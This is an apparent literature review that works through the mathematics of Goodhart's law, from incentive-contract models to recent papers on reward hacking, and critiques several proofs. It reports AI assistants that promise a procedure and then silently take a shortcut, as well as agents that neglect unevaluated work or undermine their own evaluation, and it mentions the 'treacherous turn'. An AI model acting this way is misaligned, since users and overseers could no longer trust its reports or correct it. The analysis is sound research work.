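George Baker's 1992 paper on incentive contracts comes closer to a bound. In its model, the employer doesn't see the circumstances in which the worker acts, and the measure rewards effort too much in some circumstances and too little in others. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is mathematically the same as having several tasks, since choosing an action for each circumstance amounts to choosing a list of efforts. In 1994 the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie modeled the tasks directly and called a measure *congruent* if it weights them in the same proportions as the employer's true objective.

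Write the efforts as a vector a, and suppose that they cost the agent |a|²/2. The true objective is J = f · a and the proxy is Ĵ = g · a, where f and g list how much each task contributes. The agent is risk neutral and earns b for each unit of the proxy, so the agent maximises

b(g · a) − |a|²/2

by choosing a = bg. The agent always works in the proxy's direction, and b determines only how hard. The surplus, which is the true value minus the cost of effort, is then

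S(b) = b(f · g) − b²|g|²/2

This is largest at b* = (f · g)/|g|². If θ is the angle between f and g, the maximum is

S(b*) = (|f|²/2) · cos²θ

An agent who worked towards the true objective would choose a = f and produce a surplus of |f|²/2. The best contract on the proxy therefore achieves a fraction cos²θ of the attainable surplus.

When cos θ is 0.8 and both vectors have length 1, the figures are:

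| Effort | True value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed at the true objective | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best incentive on the proxy (b = 0.8) | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Double that incentive (b = 1.6) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.00 |

The best contract achieves 64% of the attainable surplus, and doubling that contract's incentive reduces the surplus to zero. The economist Jörg Budde derives the same share, cos²θ, for risk-neutral parties and credits the cosine to Baker.

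The true value is highest in the last row of the table, even though that row looks like severe over-optimisation. True value keeps rising in proportion to b, and the surplus falls only because the cost of effort rises with b². The same downturn would occur with a perfect proxy. When θ = 0, the best incentive is b = 1, and doubling it gives a true value of 2 at a cost of 2, leaving no surplus. A larger θ lowers the peak surplus and moves it to a weaker incentive.

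The resemblance to the curves for reward model over-optimisation is therefore only in form. Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve is also a parabola, but their gold score doesn't subtract a cost of effort, so it falls only because the answers get worse. Karwowski and colleagues use a similar angle, but their true reward falls because of the limits on what a policy can do.

Noise lowers the surplus further if the agent is risk averse. With r and σ² as before, the same calculation gives a share of

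cos²θ · |g|²/(|g|² + rσ²)

If rσ² is a quarter of |g|², the second factor is 0.8 and the share in the example falls from 64% to 51%. Baker's *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002) describes performance measures by two such parameters, distortion and risk. Either is a reason for weaker incentives. Gibbons's *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (2001) includes "get what you pay for" problems among models that leave out risk aversion.

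The angle also depends on the cost of effort, so it cannot be calculated from the proxy and the true objective alone. If two tasks are equally valuable and equally costly, a proxy that counts only one of them achieves half of the attainable surplus. If the omitted task is four times as costly, the share rises to 80%, because an ideal agent would do little of that task anyway.

Adding measures helps if they point in different directions. If the agent is risk-neutral, the employer can choose any combination of the measures, and the share of the attainable surplus it gets becomes the squared cosine of the angle between f and the closest combination. If the employer can separately measure K of N equally valuable and equally costly tasks, that share is K/N.

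All of these are exact formulas, and the basic one can be turned into a bound. Suppose a designer knows the lengths of f and g but knows only a lower bound c on the cosine. Setting b = c|f|/|g| yields a share 2cc′ − c² of the attainable surplus when the actual cosine is c′. This share is at least c² whenever c′ is at least c, so the regret is at most 1 − c² of the attainable surplus. Overestimating the cosine can eliminate the surplus, as happens when the designer sets the incentive for a cosine of 0.8 and the actual cosine is 0.4.

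### Features that the proxy ignores

In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied an AI system that optimizes a proxy objective as far as possible. The proxy leaves out some of what matters, as do the incomplete contracts that inspired the model.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth sets out the model and criticises it. The world has n features, such as happiness and beauty, and each has a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all n features, but the proxy depends on only k of them and increases with each of those. A cost function that increases with every feature determines which states are feasible.

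The first theorem is that if optimisation converges to a feasible state where the proxy is as high as possible, every feature that the proxy ignores is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an ignored feature slightly and use the freed resources to raise a feature that the proxy measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor likewise stops taking care as soon as the contract rewards punctuality.

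The result depends heavily on the assumption that cost increases with every feature. Under this assumption, cutting an ignored feature always frees resources. This rules out cases where the tasks help each other, such as when drilling pupils in basic skills also makes it easier to teach them to think.

In Neth's main example, true utility is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can go below zero, and a state is affordable if

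2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state the resources allow has both features at about 3.32, for a true utility of 6.64. Maximising x alone ends at about (4.25, 0). An optimiser that starts at (3, 3) has some unused resources, so it can at first raise x without lowering y, which takes true utility from 6 to about 6.58. After that it can raise x only by giving up y, and true utility ends at 4.25. If it starts at (2, 2) instead, true utility rises overall, from 4 to 4.25.

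Driving the ignored features to their minimum is not always harmful, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. For every level of true utility, the states that stay within the resource limit and provide at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set, leaving aside the features' lower limits. Trading some features for others indefinitely would therefore either exhaust the resources or push true utility below that level.

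They prove that optimising an incomplete proxy can do unlimited harm exactly when Compactness holds. For any proxy and any level of true utility, however low, there is an ignored feature such that, if its lower limit is low enough, optimisation eventually leaves true utility at or below that level. In the example, if y could fall to −10, maximising x would leave true utility at about −5.7.

Without Compactness, maximising the proxy can also maximise true utility. Suppose feasible states satisfy x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. Giving up one unit of x allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much to true utility as the lost unit of x did, so the trade always raises it.

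Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because the start at (2, 2) satisfies it, yet the optimiser ends with higher true utility than it started with, since y can't fall below zero. It is too strong because it excludes any true utility with a lower bound. For example, passing x + y through an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1 preserves the ranking of states, and the proxy fails just as before, but Compactness no longer holds.

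The second objection counts against using the theorem as a general account of Goodhart's law, because a proxy can do plenty of damage without doing unlimited damage. It doesn't affect the theorem itself, because unlimited harm is impossible when true utility has a lower bound, so a condition equivalent to unlimited harm has to exclude that case.

Neth proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires every feasible state with the highest true utility to have some ignored feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then never reaches the true optimum. *Actual Balance* requires that some ignored feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state where that feature is at its minimum has lower true utility than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then eventually reduces true utility below its starting level.

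Both results follow almost immediately from the first theorem. Since optimisation ends with every ignored feature at its minimum, Actual Balance comes close to assuming that the end state is bad. In the example, it holds when starting from (3, 3), because no feasible state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails when starting from (2, 2). Neth thinks the condition is plausible when the current state of the world is reasonably well balanced. One of the paper's examples is a university department that maximises its publication count and stops caring whether the papers are significant.

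Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss*, or regret, is the best attainable true utility minus the true utility achieved by optimising the proxy. *Actual proxy loss* is the starting true utility minus that same achieved utility. The two losses are about 2.40 and 1.75 when starting from (3, 3), and about 2.40 and −0.25 when starting from (2, 2). The balance conditions make these losses positive but don't limit their size. The theorem about Compactness is more like a proof that no bound exists, because the loss can grow without limit unless there is a known limit to how far the ignored features can fall. The results describe only where optimisation ends, so they don't show how soon the damage begins.

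Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggest changing the proxy as optimisation proceeds. At each state, the new proxy covers only the two features that add the most and the least true utility per unit of resources. The optimiser moves resources between these two and holds all other features constant. Under Compactness, this converges to the true optimum, where every feature adds the same amount per unit. Neth objects that a designer who could measure all this would have little need for a proxy. A less demanding alternative, which Neth calls "chill optimization", is to stop as soon as things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. This works only if somebody notices in time and the AI system allows people to switch it off.

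### Five axioms for reward hacking

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI agents, and claim to prove that any optimised agent will neglect whatever its evaluation doesn't cover. They start from five axioms, the first four of which they think no alignment researcher should find deniable:

- The quality of an agent's work has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
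- The evaluation reduces these to K numbers, with K less than N.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's total effort is limited.
- An agent with T tools has at least T + αT(T − 1)/2 dimensions of quality, where α is a constant above 0 and at most 1.

Proposition 1 relies on the first four. It states that the agent puts no more effort than it ideally should into dimensions outside the evaluation, and usually less, and that true value ends up below the attainable maximum. The proof also needs an assumption about the agent's behaviour that isn't among the axioms. If wᵢ is the true importance of dimension i and rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if dimension i had the weight

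λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it

(1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's objective that the agent has absorbed. Given these weights, the neglect is easy to prove. The dimensions outside the evaluation have the lowest weights relative to their true importance, so they lose effort to the others. (The claim about true value also needs a further condition. If one dimension matters so much that both an ideal agent and the actual one put all their effort into it, nothing is lost.)

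The proposition doesn't follow without the assumed weights. Suppose an evaluation reports a single number, the true value. Then K is 1, which is less than N, so the second axiom holds, but an agent that maximises this number causes no loss. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model allows the same possibility, because a risk-neutral agent who receives the whole benefit has no reason to misdirect effort.

Wang and Huang reply that a single score combines every dimension into one number and so controls only one direction in the space of qualities. But if the score is accurate, that is the only direction the agent needs. In Baker's terms, the loss depends on the angle between the evaluation and the goal, not on how many numbers the evaluation produces. Real evaluations surely have somewhat wrong weights, but this inaccuracy doesn't follow from their being finite.

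Wang and Huang define a *distortion index*, Dᵢ, as the agent's weight on a dimension divided by that dimension's true importance. They say that, when effort is equally productive everywhere, the agent puts too much effort into an evaluated dimension if its index is above 1 and too little if it is below 1. They attribute sycophancy to the fact that people who rate answers can't always tell an uncomfortable truth from a pleasing mistake, so the reward model overweights user satisfaction and the agent puts too much effort into it.

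The cut-off at 1 is wrong. With two equally important dimensions, λ = 0.5, and an evaluation that covers only the first dimension with a weight of 0.8, the index is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The cut-off implies that both get too little effort, which is impossible if the agent has a fixed total to divide between them. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights, so the first dimension gets 76% instead of the ideal 50%.

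As long as every dimension gets some effort, the index does identify the extremes, since the dimension with the highest index gets too much effort and the one with the lowest gets too little. Wang and Huang add that a designer can calculate the index before deployment by taking the gradients of the reward model and asking experts for the true weights. But the calculation also needs λ, which the designer has to get by comparing how a trained agent behaves with and without evaluation.

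Proposition 1 shows that some loss occurs but not how much, so it is not a bound. The loss is easy to calculate in the square-root case, where the agent achieves a share of the best possible true value equal to the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true ones. In the two-dimensional example, the cosine is 0.96, so moving effort from an even split to 76% and 24% loses only about 4% of the true value.

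### Does hacking grow with the number of tools?

Proposition 2 concerns agents that use tools, such as search engines and code interpreters. Wang and Huang argue that every tool adds at least one dimension of quality and every interacting pair adds another, because the agent has to pass results correctly from one tool to the next. By the fifth axiom, the number of dimensions grows at least in proportion to T², where T is the number of tools. If the evaluation budget grows more slowly than T², the share of dimensions it covers tends to zero.

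That division is correct, but the quadratic growth is an assumption made in the fifth axiom. With α = 0.1, 10 tools create as few as 15 dimensions, and an evaluation that can cover five dimensions per tool can cover them all. It can cover at most 84% of the dimensions with 100 tools and about 10% with 1,000.

Wang and Huang defend the axiom by saying that if α were zero, the tools would be independent and there would be no point in combining them. But combining tools could still be useful if each one interacted with at most 10 others, however many there were. Tools and pairs together would then create at most 6T dimensions by this count, and a budget that grows in proportion to T could keep up. The axiom requires each new tool to interact, on average, with a fixed fraction of all existing tools, an assumption that would need checking for actual systems. A test of whether the whole task succeeded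 could also catch bad interactions without anybody listing them.

The step from low coverage to severe hacking has a larger gap. Wang and Huang say that distortion increases as coverage falls and cite Proposition 1 for this, but Proposition 1 doesn't prove it. It isn't always true, either. Let all dimensions be equally important, with the same square-root returns, λ = 0.5, and an evaluation that gives each dimension it covers its correct weight. The third column assumes instead that the evaluation has a fixed total weight, so that each covered dimension counts for more as coverage falls:

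| Share of dimensions covered | Loss with fixed weight per dimension | Loss with fixed total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 33% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 45% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 80% |

In the middle column the loss rises and then nearly disappears. When an evaluation covers almost nothing, it diverts little of the agent's effort, and the agent spreads most of it according to the objective it has absorbed. In the third column the agent puts more and more of its effort into a few dimensions, and Wang and Huang's prediction holds. Their axioms don't determine which column describes a real system. A training process that optimizes hard for a handful of tests seems closer to the third, so the prediction may well be right in practice, but they haven't proved it.

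To help settle the question, they suggest giving the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measuring its quality on dimensions that the evaluation doesn't cover.

Wang and Huang also offer two conjectures about agents that can damage the evaluation itself, for instance by producing work too complicated to check. Below some level of capability, an agent does best to put all its effort into the work. Above that level, extra work brings so little reward that the agent gains more by making the evaluation less effective, and the designer may end up worse off with a more capable agent. Wang and Huang say they have only a partial argument for this. Holmstrom and Milgrom had already noted that an agent may waste resources on manipulating a measure, and that this is a reason for weaker incentives even without noise.

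### When people respond to the rule

In another line of economic work, relationships found in data break down because the people they describe change their behaviour. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised using relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of a new policy, because people made their past decisions under the old one. For example, if a government has usually kept inflation low, an unexpected rise may lead firms to hire more workers. Once the government raises inflation deliberately and regularly, firms come to expect it and the relationship between inflation and hiring disappears. Lucas proposed modelling how people make decisions, so that the model can also predict how they will respond to the new policy.

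Christopher Hennessy and Goodhart himself applied this idea to machine learning in 2020. According to Majka and El-Mhamdi, Hennessy and Goodhart consider a regulator who trains a predictive model on data about people, who can then alter their data to get a more favourable decision. The aim is to make the model account for that response from the start.

A small example shows how people's response to a score damages its predictions. A lender wants to predict applicants' true quality, which has a variance of 1, from a record that initially shows it exactly. The lender's score gives each point on the record a weight of β. Applicants can add m points to their record at a cost of m²/(2c), where c is higher for people who find this easier. They gain βm, so each adds βc points.

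If c were the same for everyone, all the records would rise by the same amount and the lender could subtract it. Suppose instead that c varies between applicants with a variance of 1 and is unrelated to quality. In the original data, the best weight is 1 and the prediction is perfect. When the lender applies that weight to applicants who know it, the mean squared error is 1, even after correcting for the average increase. The lender would do as well by ignoring the records and predicting the average for everyone.

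Refitting the model to the altered records lowers the weight, which reduces the reward for altering them. Repeated refitting settles at a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. A lender who anticipates the response and commits to a weight can do slightly better, with a weight of 0.59 and an error of 0.29. The lender benefits from using a lower weight than the data seem to justify, for much the same reason that Holmstrom and Milgrom's school should pay less for test results than they appear to be worth.

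Lucas's critique sets no limit on how wrong a prediction can be. To set one, the designer needs to know how easily people can change what the rule measures. In the lender's example, if no applicant's c exceeds some maximum, then every record overstates quality by an amount between zero and β times that maximum. Choosing the applicant with the best record then loses at most that much true quality, by the argument for uniform errors. The limit doesn't depend on how many people apply, but it rises with β, because applicants have more reason to alter their records when the records count for more.

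## What the papers claim as new and whom they cite

The recent papers on Goodhart's law disagree about how new their subject is. Majka and El-Mhamdi write that the law "remained unformalised" until a few recent attempts. Wang and Huang write that their central idea, that an agent neglects whatever its evaluation leaves out, "is not new in economics".

Both statements are defensible because one concerns the name "Goodhart's law" and the other concerns the mathematics. The earliest attempt that Majka and El-Mhamdi list dates from 2018, and they may well be right that few people had proved theorems under that name before then. But Holmstrom and Milgrom had worked out by 1991 what happens when pay depends on an incomplete measure, and Baker followed a year later, so the remark that the law was unformalised is misleading about the history of the mathematics.

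### Claims to be first

El-Mhamdi and Hoang make the clearest claim of priority. They say that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to establish a direct mathematical link between Goodhart's law and the tail of the error. The closest older result is Dawid's theorem about extreme measurements, described in the section on harder selection. Dawid published it in 1973, two years before Goodhart made his remark, so he could not have linked it to the law. The older statistical work therefore doesn't contradict their claim as worded, although the limit itself was already known.

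El-Mhamdi and Hoang's claim to novelty is harder to defend against newer work. Their paper is dated October 2024, and Kwa and his co-authors had already published similar results, first in the 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* and then in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain in a footnote that their paper stalled while one of them worked at Google, because some internal reviewers objected to its mention of YouTube. The newest work they cite in their introduction and related-work discussion is from 2021, so they had probably drafted most of the paper before the post appeared. The two groups seem to have reached the result independently, and who was first depends on whether one goes by drafting or publication.

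In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues called their definition of reward hacking the first formal one. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw and co-authors, offers a new definition. The two claims are compatible because the definitions describe different things. Skalse's group defined hackability, a property of a pair of reward functions. Laidlaw's group wanted a definition that separates reasonable proxies from unrelated rewards and sets a threshold below which a policy's true reward counts as hacked.

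The two definitions give different results when the proxy is the true reward with its sign reversed. This pair is hackable under the 2022 definition, since the two functions rank policies in opposite orders. Under the newer definition, the reversed reward isn't a proxy because its correlation with the true reward is negative, so optimising it doesn't count as reward hacking. The newer definition seems closer to what people mean by reward hacking, but whether something counts then depends on the choice of base policy.

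*Correlated Proxies* also claims to be the first to study occupancy-measure regularisation as a remedy for reward hacking. The claim is limited to that application. The paper cites a 2016 imitation-learning method that matches occupancy measures, and work by Nika and colleagues (2024) that uses a form of the same regularisation for language models, but only in deterministic environments. It describes Huang's work on the chi-squared penalty as the most relevant to its own, and it doesn't claim that the underlying inequality is new.

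It gives less credit to offline reinforcement learning, noting only "a superficial resemblance", on the grounds that offline methods suffer from gaps in the data, whereas reward hacking comes from a wrong reward function. This distinction works for a hand-written proxy such as average traffic speed, but it is much weaker for a reward model, which is often wrong because its training data lacked coverage. The mathematics is also more than superficially similar, because researchers in both fields use the density ratio to bound errors.

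Karwowski's and Kwa's groups describe their results in the abstracts of *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* and *Catastrophic Goodhart* without claiming to be the first to prove them.

### Papers that say what they borrowed

Bakshi and Bose call their mathematics "elementary." They claim as new only bounding the error on the robot planner's own proposals and following the consequences through a whole run. They credit an earlier planning method with the rule for weighting plans, and Zhu's group with the estimate of how many labels a scorer needs.

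Bakshi and Bose also accurately describe Lemma 1 as centring and tightening Huang's bound, but the main theorem of *Correlated Proxies* had already done the centring. Centring means subtracting the average error, so that the bound is zero when behaviour has not changed. Their main additions are the best plan weights for a given error spread, the threshold at which the planner should stop searching, and the measurements. The measurements seem the most valuable of these, since nobody could have deduced them from the inequality.

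El-Mhamdi and Hoang are similarly modest about technique. They say that once they have set up their model, the proofs are mostly direct derivations.

Wang and Huang credit Holmstrom and Milgrom with the basic result about neglected tasks and describe part of their Proposition 1 as an instance of it. They also credit Baker and the economists who developed the theory of incomplete contracts. Their claimed contributions are the translation to AI systems, the distortion index and the argument that hacking gets worse as agents acquire more tools.

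The borrowed result about neglect is sound if one grants the assumed weights. The errors described in the section on economic models are mostly in the index and the argument about tools, so an acknowledgement of precedent shouldn't make readers less careful with the parts that weren't borrowed.

Wang and Huang also present their conjecture about agents that damage their own evaluation as the first economic formalisation of Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. The conjecture captures the sudden change but not the treachery, because the weak agent isn't pretending and just has nothing to gain from sabotage yet.

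### Claims wider than the proofs

Majka and El-Mhamdi describe their formalisation as independence-free, and a table in their paper labels their results as making no assumption about independence. But they analyse only joint normality and one family of pairings between an exponential goal and a heavy-tailed error. The table's cells for heavy-tailed goals are empty.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's abstract says that when the goal and the error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the Goodhart effect. Their theorem supports this only for normal distributions, and with a condition on the variances. A paper they cite, by Kwa's group, had already given a counterexample in which a light-tailed proxy is noisy only for mediocre answers. The average true value levels off in that example, which Majka and El-Mhamdi would classify as weak Goodhart, but they predict benign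 Goodhart.

They also say that their heavy-tailed case subsumes El-Mhamdi and Hoang's findings. It can't, because those findings mostly concern independent errors and the new case requires a particular dependence. The new case is another example of how selection can fail.

### A theorem that claims inevitability

The titles of some recent papers on language models differ more from what the papers prove. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) studies AI assistants that agree to follow a procedure and then do something else. In the main test, a user asks an assistant to read fifty files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then processes them all with a single batch command. The *compliance gap* is the share of sessions in which the assistant says it follows the procedure, minus the share in which it does so according to its action log.

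Shin tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. In 60 sessions without added emphasis in the request, no model read the files individually, although at least 90% of sessions included a promise to do so. Shin explains this failure with a theorem called "RLHF Goodhart Inevitability". RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to train a language model on people's preferences.

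The theorem has three assumptions:

- What the user gets out of a session depends only on the assistant's behaviour.
- The reward in training depends only on its text.
- For every policy that earns the highest reward, behaviour still varies when the text is the same.

The conclusion is that the average compliance gap is positive for a policy that training selects by rewarding helpful-sounding text.

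The first step of the proof is meant to show that the reward is hackable, using a definition from Skalse's group. Under that definition, a reward is hackable only if some policy earns more reward than another but is worse for the user. If every text earns the same reward, no policy earns more than any other, so the reward isn't hackable, yet all three assumptions can still hold. The step fails because it assumes that if no such pair of policies exists, the reward must determine what the user gets, when policies with equal rewards can still differ in value to the user.

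The next steps are closer to working. Shin takes a policy with the highest reward and, from the behaviours that occur alongside its texts, builds a second policy that always produces the best of them. The second policy earns the same reward and serves the user better. In Shin's notation, however, a policy chooses only the text, and the text and the environment together determine the behaviour, so the second policy would need to choose its actions separately. Allowing this is an easy repair, and a realistic one because language models choose which tools to call.

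The repaired step contradicts the third assumption. The second policy has the highest possible reward, so the assumption requires its behaviour to vary, but the proof constructs it to behave in one fixed way. To avoid this, the assumption would have to apply only to the policy that training finds, which would make it a claim about training that the proof doesn't establish.

The conclusion doesn't follow even with that change. Suppose training rewards politeness, and a perfectly polite assistant promises in 50% of its sessions to follow the procedure but follows it in 90%. The reward depends only on text and is at its maximum, the behaviour varies, and a better policy exists. But the compliance gap is 50% minus 90%, or −40 percentage points.

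Shin's condition about helpful-sounding text might rule this out, if it means that the trained assistant always makes the promise. The gap is then positive whenever the assistant sometimes breaks it. But an assistant can vary its behaviour and still keep the promise. It could read all the files individually, as promised, in a different order each time, and the gap would be zero even if the user preferred one of the orders. A positive gap therefore requires assuming that the assistant sometimes disobeys, which is what the theorem was supposed to explain.

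Shin's argument does support the claim that a reward based only on text does not favour a compliant assistant over a non-compliant one that produces the same text. This useful warning resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's point about unmeasured work, which Shin cites. The argument shows that non-compliance is possible, and perhaps likely if shortcuts are easier, but it does not show that non-compliance is inevitable. Shin also calls the failure regressional Goodhart, which fits poorly because the reward leaves behaviour out altogether instead of measuring it with noise.

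Shin's own experiments also suggest this. A single correction brought compliance to 100% in all 30 sessions that tested it. Removing the tools for batch work raised compliance from 0% to about 75%, and when the task was to record a reason for each decision, models complied 97% of the time. Shin describes the gap as a correctable default. The experiments are good evidence of a common and serious failure in those models, and that evidence doesn't depend on the theorem.

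According to a second theorem, nobody can detect the gap from text alone. Its proof assumes that the part of behaviour that text doesn't predict on average is statistically independent of the text, which immediately implies the claimed lack of information. The proof doesn't establish how much the text does predict. When six language models judged from the text whether sessions were compliant, their average accuracy was 40% to 53%, compared with about 33% for random guessing, so the text probably contains some information.

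### Who cites whom

The table lists seven papers' claims and their sources. The last column gives a close precedent that the paper doesn't name in its introduction or related-work discussion, though the paper may cite it in an appendix or the bibliography.

| Paper | What it presents as its contribution | Assumption that carries the result | Precedents it cites | Close precedent not named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
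| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | First mathematical link between Goodhart's law and the error's tail | Error independent of the goal, in the main results | Lucas; Campbell; statistical learning theory | Dawid (1973) |
| *Correlated Proxies* | New definition of reward hacking; first use of occupancy-measure regularisation against it | Proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy | Taylor's quantilizers; Huang's group | Hammersley; Chapman and Robbins |
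| Majka and El-Mhamdi | Removing the independence assumption; a classification of outcomes | Joint normality, or one family of pairings with a heavy-tailed error | El-Mhamdi and Hoang; Kwa's group | Galton's regression slope |
| Wang and Huang | Multitask model applied to AI; distortion index; effect of adding tools | Agent's weights are a stated mix of the evaluation's and the true ones | Holmstrom and Milgrom; Baker | Feltham and Xie |
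| Marklund and colleagues | Conditions under which optimising a fixed objective leads to catastrophe | Rewards independent across outcomes or known categories | Holmstrom and Milgrom; Taylor; Karwowski's group | Russo and Zou |
| Shin | Inevitability of the compliance gap; first benchmark for following procedures | Behaviour varies for the same text, and training favours promises | Skalse's group; Holmstrom and Milgrom | None closer than those cited |
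| Bakshi and Bose | Bounding a scorer's error on the planner's own proposals | A known limit on the error's spread across those proposals | Huang's group; Gao's group | Hammersley; Chapman and Robbins |

The papers cite recent AI research much more consistently than older theory. At least five of the seven cite the 2022 paper by Skalse's group. At least three cite Holmstrom and Milgrom, but only Wang and Huang name Baker, whose cosine comes closest to a formula for the loss. None of the seven names Galton, Kelley, Dawid, or Smith and Winkler in its introduction or related-work discussion.

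One likely reason is that the vocabulary changed. Dawid wrote about outliers, Kelley about test scores and Hammersley about the precision of estimates. None of them used the words "proxy" and "true objective" for the problem, so a search for those words would probably miss their work. Citations of earlier work are easier to find where the vocabulary stayed the same, as when Gleave's group cited Singh and Yee.

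Majka and El-Mhamdi divide earlier work into three groups, which leave out parts of the subject's history. Under reinforcement learning, they discuss Skalse's and Kwa's work but not Taylor's quantilizers or *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, which was published two years earlier. Under supervised learning, they include only one paper, by Hennessy and Goodhart. Neither economics nor the statistics of selection has its own group. Economics appears only through Lucas's critique and the remark that incomplete contracting inspired Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Majka and El-Mhamdi's own result for normal distributions belongs to the statistics of selection.

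Marklund and colleagues discuss principal–agent models separately, which helps to fill the first of these omissions. Shin cites much older work, from the 1970s, on how organisations say one thing and do another and on the costs of delegating to an agent. Shin describes the theorems as instances of several such theories, but mostly by analogy, so the long list of precedents doesn't show where the proofs came from. In one case Shin first compares the assistant's text to a model in which communication becomes meaningless noise, then prefers a model in which communication is carefully designed to persuade.

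The theorems' names, like their history, are unsettled. They include Shin's "Inevitability", Ding and Wang's "Floor" and Marklund's "Goldilocks' Law". None of the theorems discussed in the preceding sections is called a "Goodhart bound", but this is weak evidence about the wider literature because it comes from a few dozen selected works rather than a systematic search of the databases.

A missing citation is also weak evidence of what an author knows. Marklund and colleagues list 41 references, including Strathern's paper but not Goodhart's, although they write that their main result "formalizes Goodhart's Law". They also don't cite Russo and Zou, whose proof resembles the proof of that result. But Benjamin Van Roy, one of the three authors, has written several papers with Daniel Russo, including one that uses mutual information to analyse how an algorithm learns. He very probably knows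 the earlier proof, and may not have thought of a paper on data analysis as a paper about Goodhart's law.
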